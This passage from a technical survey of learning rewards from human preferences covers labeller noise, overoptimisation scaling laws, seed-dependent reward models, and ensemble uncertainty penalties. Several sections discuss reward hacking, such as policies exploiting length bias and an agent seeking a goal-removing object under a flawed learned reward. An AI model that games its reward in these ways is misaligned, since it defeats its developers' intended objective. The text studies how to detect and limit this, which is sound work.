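labels. For a gap of 1 and a 5% error rate, this is about 324 labels at $\beta = 0.1$ and 32,400 at $\beta = 0.01$. At $\beta = 0$, no number is enough. This complicates the advice to ask about pairs on which people are evenly split. If the split comes from inattention, each new answer is close to a coin toss.

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. He started with 57,477 votes, dropped the ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes with no real cycles (p = 0.008). A single score per model therefore cannot fully explain the votes.

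The misfit is small, though. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing estimates that more than half of that is sampling noise. The evidence also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). Inattention is only one possible cause, because pooling votes across different prompts and people can also create cycles.

Data on how people reach their answers, such as response times, may help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle had six times as much effect on the log-odds of the choice for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally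 close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging essays or code is much more complex than judging angles, so response times may be harder to interpret for those tasks.

### Disagreement between people

Pooling answers from many people adds another unknown, because some of them may be unreliable or consistently wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and models the log-odds of their preferences as $\alpha_k$ times the difference in reward. A positive value means the expert is informative, zero means their answers are noise, and a negative value means the learner should reverse them.

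This model has the same sign problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners. Suppose seven experts answer honestly and three give reversed answers. Multiplying the reward and all ten trust values by −1 changes no prediction, so the answers fit equally well if the three are honest and the seven are giving reversed answers. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. When that was true in their synthetic tests, the method chose the right sign about 99% of the time. More answers from the same ten experts could not test that assumption.

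Even when everyone is honest, the cause of a disagreement may be unclear. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that the Bradley-Terry model can only express disagreement as a smaller gap in reward. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous two-way choices reveal the average preference but not what produces it. For example, an even split fits all three situations in this table.

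| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees with themselves | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers inconsistently | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer each option | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A 70–30 split is also ambiguous, because up to 60% of people might have no preference and be choosing at random, while everyone else prefers the more popular option.

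The right way to handle disagreement between people depends on its cause. Averaging makes sense if people are inconsistent, but if two groups want different things, a system might need to serve them differently. Asking some people the same question twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable, and letting people decline to choose reveals how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that both are necessary to distinguish inconsistency, conflicting preferences and lack of preference. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous choices stayed near chance at picking the right way to handle disagreement, even with 512 answers per question. Adding repeated questions and the option to decline made the rule reliable.

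## Adding preference data to language-model reward models

Comparisons of text responses fit the same framework as comparisons of robot clips, with a prompt in place of the starting state and a whole response in place of the clip. To build the reward model, developers usually replace the last layer of a trained language model with one that outputs a single number. They then fit the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices, as before.

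People only compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons can't determine a constant added to the reward of every response to that prompt. This constant may differ from prompt to prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), but it doesn't affect which response to a given prompt has the highest reward.

Developers use the learned reward in two main ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. Both methods move the policy away from its starting point, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence $K$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, $K$ is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 responses and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

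### How the true gain grows with data

Measuring how much a learned reward improves with data is hard when nobody knows the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of human labellers and defining its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on the labels.

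As the policy moved further from its starting point, the true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d = \sqrt{K}$ and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the policy reaches responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping, much as the Reacher network rewarded extreme speed. Random errors in the learned reward don't explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance.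 A response that scores 4 above the mean then has an expected true reward 2 above the mean. The score exaggerates the gain, but choosing a higher-scoring response still gives a better one on average.

More comparisons gave higher true rewards and less of this overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, but training once on four times as many helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size.

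Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The proof assumes a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy does not depend on the rewards, so its average reward is the mean of that distribution.

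The dataset covers at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. It carries no information about any other response. The best a learner can hope for is therefore to pick the best of those $2pM$. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that response beats the mean, or zero if none does. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

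The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second replaces the largest of several exponentials with their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The limit from $K$ has the same form. A standard inequality shows that a policy within $K$ of the starting policy can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ for the best $t$. Both limits apply, so the gain can't exceed the smaller one:

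$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a learner can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives a complete ranking. If the policy is allowed to move far enough, it picks the highest-ranked relevant response. For large datasets, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the limit. The gain grows at the same rate with noisy Bradley-Terry answers if the learner ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win.

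If $K$ is large enough not to matter and we ignore the constants, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons multiplies the gain by $\sqrt{\log 10^6/\log 10^3} = \sqrt 2$, an increase of about 41%. Increasing the gain by another 41% would take a trillion comparisons in total.

If $K$ is the smaller term, more comparisons don't raise the limit. For example, if the policy picks the best of 16 responses and each response in the collection is relevant to one prompt in a thousand, then after about 2,600 comparisons only a larger $K$ can raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing $K$ in line with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

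To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Learners with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then tested the learners on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest true gain each learner reached at any $n$.

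With error-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in this gain. For the smallest learner and best-of-$n$ sampling, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. With noisy labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained about 95–96%.

The experiment is strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest learner, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The tests consistently favoured the square root only for the two larger learners with error-free labels. The choice matters for extrapolation, because under $\log M$ going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons would double the gain instead of increasing it by 41%. Each fitted curve also had a free starting level, so the fits support the shape of the curve more than the 41% figure.

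The proof doesn't fully explain the result either. It assumes that the learner has no information about responses outside the dataset, but every test response was outside it. The learners must have generalised from one response to another. The theory represents this generalisation only crudely, through $p$.

The larger datasets also contained more prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would achieve. Which responses people compare also matters in theory. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result by Pukdee and colleagues that learning from a finite dataset depends on the margins between responses and on how the comparisons connect them.

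A bigger limitation is that the model that defines the true reward also generates the labels. In the noisy version, 34% of the labels were wrong, but the errors followed the Bradley-Terry model that the learners assumed. The experiment did not include a labeller who regularly overlooks mistakes in confident answers. Gao and colleagues excluded human error in the same way. The 41% therefore measures how fast sampling error and coverage gaps shrink when the learners' model of the labeller is right.

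### Fifteen million human votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used real votes instead. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

The effect of more data depended on the test. All three models improved steadily on tests that paired a good response with one that contained a planted error or wandered off topic. Other tests had checkable answers in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The largest model improved on all of these, the middle one improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none, so the same votes helped only a model capable enough to learn from them. On tests of which response people or GPT-4 liked better, no model kept improving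 with more data.

The votes also corrected the models' early tendency to exaggerate StackExchange users' preference for longer answers. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the first group stayed roughly stable, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. More data could help because the dataset contained many exceptions to the rule that longer is better, whereas the robot experiments in which the larger cube always had the same colour contained no exceptions to that pattern.

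Wang and colleagues suspect that this correction is one reason the scores for matching people's tastes stalled. They used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses, then scored the picks on two benchmarks that use an AI judge. For the largest model, the score on AlpacaEval peaked after 0.6 million comparisons, while the score on Arena-Hard kept rising until 10 million. Arena-Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's is asked only which response is best and tends to favour long ones. More votes from StackExchange bring a reward model closer to the preferences of StackExchange users, which other judges may not share.

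But style can't be the whole explanation. Even after Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, more data didn't improve the scores on human and GPT-4 preferences. They leave the reason as an open question.

### Identical comparisons, different rewards

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same comparisons often learn different things, a difference that an average gain in reward doesn't show. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. From each copy they then trained five reward models on the same data, again with different seeds.

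On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretrained copies scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning widened the differences between reward models because it produced responses less like those in the training data. Reward models that shared a pretrained copy gave more similar scores, which limits how much an ensemble of them can protect against errors. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't vary the number of comparisons, so more data might have made the models' scores more similar.

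Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of preference data in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They started from a difference between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom".

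To measure this more systematically, they used a psychological dictionary of words about agency (individual goals, such as success) and communion (relationships, such as friendship). Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma. The order reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The underlying language models showed the same difference in how likely they were to use these words, even before preference training.

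Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. They also tried a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. The last row of the table shows reward models that other researchers had trained.

| Preference data | Comparisons | Difference in values after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Feedback | 13,000 to 53,000 | Llama and Gemma still differ, but less with more data |
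| Unified Feedback | 106,000 | Largely gone between Llama and Gemma; Qwen still differs from both |
| Skywork | 77,000 | Llama and Gemma still differ |
| Several open datasets | Over 630,000 | Llama and Gemma still differ strikingly |

In the Skywork run, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed only during the first third of training. The gap between Qwen and the others didn't narrow.

The last row, which seems to be the best evidence that data can't remove the bias, is hard to interpret because those reward models had an extra training objective. It preserved the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too. The controlled runs suggest that about 100,000 comparisons can remove one difference between one pair of base models while leaving others in place.

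Ambiguity is a plausible explanation. Ordinary preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is better than freedom, so many rewards that rank the two differently fit the data equally well, and the base model determines which ranking is learned. If so, a few hundred comparisons of the two values might help more than another 100,000 general ones. Christian and colleagues didn't try this.

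The experiments were also limited to single-word answers and reward models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have kept the models closer to their starting points. But the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" in the base models generally grew with model size, so larger reward models may start further apart.

### Quantity or curation

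*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer the strongest evidence that more preference data alone improves a reward model. The project gathered 40 million comparisons and trained its main models on 26 million of them. Its reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. When the reward models were used to pick the best of $n$ responses on five tasks with checkable answers, results kept improving as $n$ grew, with one exception among the smaller models.

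But heavy curation had reduced the data to these 26 million comparisons. People checked some labels by hand, and language models judged others using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Automatic filters then kept comparisons whose labels agreed with reward models trained on the checked data.

Liu and colleagues tested the effects of quantity and curation separately on an early version of their dataset, which had 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not produce a better model than the one they started with. Results kept improving as they added curated data, and the largest gains came when they added the most. Yet 1.8% of the dataset, about 290,000 comparisons, was enough to beat the best earlier open model.

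Much of the benefit came from better human labels. In the first round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Another test varied how much help the same people got with similar sets of comparisons.

| What the labellers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
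| Also notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full procedure produced eight times the gain of ordinary labelling, as one would expect if labellers often miss the evidence. Someone who only reads two programs may prefer the neater one even though running it would show that it fails, and asking more people to read the programs wouldn't reveal the failure.

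Some of the comparisons that the curation discarded were informative but had been labelled backwards. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on discarded comparisons and added them to the training data, the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

StackExchange votes produced steady gains even though nobody checked them one by one, but Wang and colleagues had first chosen the site. Reward models trained on 800,000 comparisons from a single source scored 84.4 on the RewardBench benchmark with StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so the quality of the voting seems to have mattered more than the range of topics.

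The clearest case of a reward model continuing to improve as data is added involves no human judgements. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, trained a reward model for language-model agents that shop online, do household chores or run science experiments in simulated environments. From each state, a search program tried many continuations and recorded how well they turned out. The reward model learned to predict the average outcome, then chose the best of five attempts by an agent.

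With about 4,000 training states, the agent's average score over nine kinds of task was 57.6, compared with 52.1 when an untrained language model made the choices. With the full set of roughly 48,000 states, it was 61.5. The score rose by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the data and showed no sign of levelling off. Six of the nine kinds of task were absent from the reward model's training.

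The labels in this experiment measure the outcome the agent is supposed to achieve. Trying more continuations from a state makes its label more accurate, because the errors average out. More votes have the same effect only if the voters' mistakes are random.

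## Testing a learned reward and acting under the remaining ambiguity

Suppose a developer has 8,000 comparisons and an agent that still behaves badly. Another 8,000 will help if the main problem is sampling error, but probably not if it is ambiguity or a wrong model of the labellers. Several tests can help identify the main problem before the developer pays for more data.

### Finding out which error dominates

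The developer can start with a learning curve by training reward models on random subsets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 comparisons, training a fresh agent on each reward model, and plotting the agents' regret. The reward models' accuracy is easier to measure, but in Tien and colleagues' robot-arm tasks it kept rising while most of the agents kept failing. Measuring regret requires a true reward, which real projects lack, so people have to judge the agents instead, for example by comparing each one with the same reference agent. These judges need more time and better tools than the original labellers had, or they may repeat the labellers' mistakes.

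If regret is still falling at 8,000 comparisons, more of the same data is probably worth collecting. If regret has leveled off, the cause is harder to identify. It could be ambiguity, misspecification, or two features so strongly correlated that regret would fall only after hundreds of times as much data. Falling regret in one environment is not evidence about other environments.

Simulated answers can help explain a flat curve. The developer writes down a plausible reward, uses the assumed model of the human to generate answers to the same 8,000 questions, and checks whether the learner recovers good behaviour. If it doesn't, the developer can easily simulate a hundred times as many answers. Recovery with the larger set points to sampling error, and continued failure points to ambiguity or to a reward that the network can't represent. If the learner succeeds with 8,000 simulated answers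 but fails with 8,000 real ones, the most likely problem is the model of the human. It helps to try several simulated rewards, because the result depends on which one is chosen. For example, a network that confuses size with colour would pass easily if the simulated reward depended on colour.

Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward shows whether the reward works without the agent it was originally trained with. If the fresh agent fails, the reward may be wrong, or the agent may not have learned to maximize it, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. The developer can use the learned reward to score both the failed agent and a recording of good behaviour. If the failed agent scores higher, the reward is wrong, and if it scores lower, the agent's training is at least partly responsible. A success is less conclusive because a stronger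 or longer-trained agent may find errors in the reward that this one missed.

Another test is to train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Where they disagree, the data don't determine the reward. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten identically configured models and compared their scores on a scale from 1 to 20. For the better response to a chat prompt, the scores had an average variance of 4.2, or a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance was harmless, because each model's scores can all be shifted by a different constant. The gap between the better and the worse response, which doesn't depend on that constant, had an average variance of 2.4 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning.

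But agreement among the models doesn't show that they are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model overrates confident answers by 1 point. The scores would be the same if the models were unbiased and confident answers really were better by 1 point. Only outside evidence, such as checking whether the answers are correct, can distinguish the two cases.

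Ensemble disagreement also may not be a reliable way to choose which comparisons to collect. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which it did no better than random selection.

### Inspecting the reward and changing the environment

Michaud and colleagues used neural-network interpretability methods to study what learned reward functions respond to, and believed they were the first to do so. They measured how much the predicted reward changed when they slightly altered or blurred parts of an image, then tested their guesses with hand-made images. Their networks learned directly from the true reward, so human error played no part.

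In one grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal square, and it then covered the goal, hiding it from view. The network received images from before and after each move, but its output depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to give 1 whenever no goal was visible. The hand-made images supported this, since the network predicted a reward close to 1 when there was no goal anywhere and about 0 when there were two goals, one of them under the agent.

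This apparently serious error did little harm in the obvious test, which was to train agents on the learned reward in a new environment with two goals. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative rewards otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best option. These agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. But if the environment contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent following the learned reward would go straight to it.

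Michaud and colleagues found a similar result in the video game Seaquest. The reward network relied on the score display, and its predictions became noisy when they removed the display, but an agent trained on those noisy predictions still performed fairly well. Inspection can therefore reveal a suspicious dependence without showing whether it affects behaviour. The person inspecting the network must also recognise the dependence, which is harder with a long text than with a small grid.

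A developer can test the behaviour that a learned reward produces by training an agent on it in an altered environment. The alteration can be something that should be irrelevant, such as the colour of a cube, or something that should change the right action, such as whether a door opens. If the agent fails, that is a reason to collect data that include the change rather than more data without it. Success is evidence only about the change tested. For example, a test in the two-goal world would not have revealed the problem with the object that removes goals.

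### When a robot can stop asking for demonstrations

A learner that keeps a probability distribution over rewards can estimate its own regret. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to tell a robot when it has seen enough. The robot first draws many rewards $R_i$ from the distribution that Bayesian IRL gives after the demonstrations so far. It takes the policy $\pi$ that is best under the most probable reward, and works out how much that policy would lose if each $R_i$ were the true one:

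$$X_i = \frac{V^*_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i}}{V^*_{R_i} - V^{\text{random}}_{R_i}}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected return of the best policy, the robot's policy or a random policy. A loss of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than acting at random. If the user wants 95% confidence and there are 100 samples, the robot uses the 99th-smallest loss rather than the 95th, because 100 samples give only a rough estimate of the 95th percentile. It stops asking once this value falls below a threshold, such as 0.1.

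The rule lets the robot stop when the remaining ambiguity does no harm. In the original two-room house, the same policy is best under both the true and shaped rewards, so the robot can stop without knowing which reward is right. In the house with the stuck door, it could not. Suppose the true reward is three times as probable as the shaped one, and the robot plans to stay in B. Under the shaped reward, that plan's return is 72 below the best possible. The shaped reward keeps its 25% probability however many demonstrations the expert gives in the first house, so a 95% bound on the loss would never fall. A bound that stays high despite more data is a sign that the learner needs a different kind of data.

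In simulated grid worlds and driving tasks, the method was almost always right about whether its policy met the threshold. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that checked the policy against held-out demonstrations. A rule that stopped when the policy no longer changed was much less accurate, because several similar demonstrations in a row can leave a bad policy unchanged. Older theoretical guarantees would have required about 1.6 million demonstrations or more for a threshold of 0.1. Letting the robot choose the states in which to ask for demonstrations reduced the number needed by a further 13%.

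Trinh and colleagues also tested the method on 11 people. It stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in a grid world and 25% in a driving task, compared with 45–69% for the other two rules. The participants gave its policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The method depends on the assumptions that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$ and that the reward is linear in features the robot already has. It tolerated some noise in a simulated test, staying more than 95% accurate until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. A consistent bias is more dangerous. The short-sighted walker, for example, always chooses the reward of 1 three steps away over the reward of 10 eight steps away. As demonstrations accumulate, the robot becomes certain that the near reward is better, and its bound falls towards zero. With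 a discount factor of 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.73 at the start and the far one 4.30, so the robot stops asking while it is losing 83% of the available return.

Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating $\beta$ in a calibration stage before the demonstrations. That would help if a person's choices are noisier than expected, but no value of $\beta$ describes someone who can't see the larger reward.

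### Choosing for the worst case

Sometimes more informative data aren't available, and the robot has to act anyway. Most algorithms then pick one reward from the feasible set and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set and $L(R,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ when the true reward is $R$, the learner chooses

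$$\hat x = \arg\min_{x}\,\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} L(R,x).$$

The loss that remains with this choice measures how uninformative the data are for the task. The ambiguity hardly matters if the loss is small. If the loss is too large, no choice is safe in the worst case, so the learner needs other feedback or a weaker guarantee.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It accepts demonstrations from experts with a known bound on their suboptimality, as well as error-free comparisons of trajectories or policies. Each piece of feedback becomes a constraint on the reward. Among the rewards that satisfy all the constraints, the algorithm finds the largest difference in return between the two policies, $M$, and the smallest, $m$. It returns the midpoint, $(M+m)/2$, which can be wrong by at most $(M-m)/2$. Both searches are convex optimization problems, so the algorithm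 can solve them efficiently.

In one example, an agent drives along a road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which a person values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Rob-ReL has to estimate how much better it is to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback leave every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. Rob-ReL therefore estimates the midpoint, 0.2, and reports a largest possible error of 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback still doesn't determine which way of driving is better.

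With limited data, the algorithm has to estimate the policies and dynamics behind each constraint. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, its error is at most

$$\frac{M-m}{2} + \varepsilon,$$

where $M$ and $m$ are the values that perfect estimates would give. The number of recorded trajectories required grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and polynomially with the number of states, actions and time steps. The guarantee also needs at least one reward that satisfies every constraint with some room to spare. More recordings of the same policies reduce only $\varepsilon$. To narrow the range from $m$ to $M$, the learner needs feedback that adds a new constraint.

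How cautious this approach is depends on the loss. In the cleaning robot example, clip Y was worth 5, and the unseen clip W could be worth anything from −100 to 100. A robot that maximizes its guaranteed return always chooses Y. A robot that minimizes its maximum regret also has to account for the reward of 100 it might miss. Its regret could reach 95 if it always chooses Y, or 105 if it always chooses W. Choosing W with a probability of 47.5% lowers the maximum expected regret to about 50. That may be reasonable for recommending films, but it would be reckless if W could injure someone.

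A robot that guarantees a return by assuming the worst about everything outside its data will avoid every new route, including most of the good ones. If a safe default exists, a useful compromise is to depart from it only when the change would be better under nearly all the plausible rewards. Trinh and colleagues' second stopping rule is similar, since it is met only when the robot is confident of beating a given baseline by a chosen margin.

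### Averaging over the rewards that fit

A less cautious robot can minimise its average regret over the feasible set. Expected return is linear in the reward, so for any weights on the feasible rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R - V^\pi_R\big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R\big] - V^\pi_{\bar R}, \qquad \bar R = \mathbb{E}_R[R].$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the robot's policy. The robot can therefore average all the feasible rewards and plan with that average. For clip W, weighting all values from −100 to 100 equally gives an average of 0, so the robot chooses Y.

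Choosing the weights for averaging rewards is difficult. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally can make some expert policies more likely than others before any demonstrations are seen. The paper removes this bias by limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces, instead of the reward itself. The averages, called centroids, then have simple formulas. For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a state, the centroid gives 1 to that action and 0 to the others. In a state the expert never visits, all actions get the same reward. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert, the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, up to scale and an added constant.

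In the original environment, planning with the centroid produces an optimal policy if the model of the expert is right. In a new environment, the robot tends to repeat the expert's actions. This works in the house with the stuck door, where a robot that starts in B earns 1 per step for staying there, so it stays. But if the two controls in room A are swapped, the robot presses "go" forever and never reaches B, just like the robot that treated advantages as rewards. Cao and colleagues had already criticised the $\log\pi$ formula because it treats the expert as looking only one step ahead.

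More demonstrations improve the estimate of the centroid, which is the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. If the expert is optimal, the learner recovers the centroid exactly once it has seen every state the expert visits. But even the exact centroid may be far from the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli simulate how the resulting policies behave in small grid worlds, but do not measure how much true return they lose. The centroid is attractive mainly because it takes little compute, while worst-case planning is often computationally hard.

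### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Nobody can list the feasible rewards for a large language model. Developers instead train an ensemble of reward models and treat it as a small sample of the rewards that fit. They then have to combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

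$$\tilde R = -c \,\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R/c}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the ensemble and a smaller $c$ means more caution. As $c$ grows, the result approaches the average score, and as $c$ shrinks, it approaches the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2c$, the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −3, for an average of 1. With $c = 1$, the exact formula gives −1.4 and the variance penalty gives −1.2. With $c = 0.25$, the exact formula gives −2.6, but the variance penalty gives −7.9, far below any model's score. The normal approximation behind the variance penalty fails here because the scores fall into two groups. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, with a typical error of 71% for five models. Hahami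 and colleagues also stress that any such rule helps only if the models disagree more where they are more likely to be wrong.

Banerjee and colleagues tested dividing by the variance instead of subtracting it. Suppose one response scores 2 above the average for its prompt with a variance of 4, and another scores 1 above with a variance of 0.25. Subtracting a tenth of the variance gives 1.6 and 0.975, so the first response still ranks higher despite its more uncertain score. Dividing by the variance gives 0.5 and 4, so the second ranks higher. The table shows how often a fine-tuned language model ended up worse than it had started, for three limits on how far training could move it.

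| Language model and use of disagreement | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, none | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, subtract | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, divide | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, subtract | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, divide | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the ensemble's variance barely helped, though the test used only one penalty strength. Dividing by the variance helped a lot with the larger language model. But the measure counts only whether the language model got worse, so a method could do well by changing the model very little. In an earlier version, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the variance is riskier but may give higher rewards when the estimates are close to the truth. Their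 theory also assumes that the ensemble's errors are random noise around the true reward. In these tests, another reward model supplied the "true" reward.

Errors that the members share break that assumption. If each of $J$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the error in their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

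With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging four models reduces the variance to 62.5% of a single model's, and no number of models can reduce it below 50%. The expected disagreement between the models is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, so an uncertainty penalty based on it shrinks as the models share more error, even though averaging then removes less of that error.

Ensemble members that share a starting point tend to have a high $\rho$, because they all rely on the same pretraining where the comparisons don't settle which response is better. This is a likely reason why Eisenstein and colleagues got more similar scores from reward models that started from the same pretrained copy. Using different random seeds in the final stage of training makes little difference. Starting from different language models helps, but the members still share any mistakes in the comparisons themselves. If labellers consistently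 favour confident answers, every member learns to do the same. More comparisons from those labellers would make the members agree more closely, which would shrink the penalty without correcting the error.

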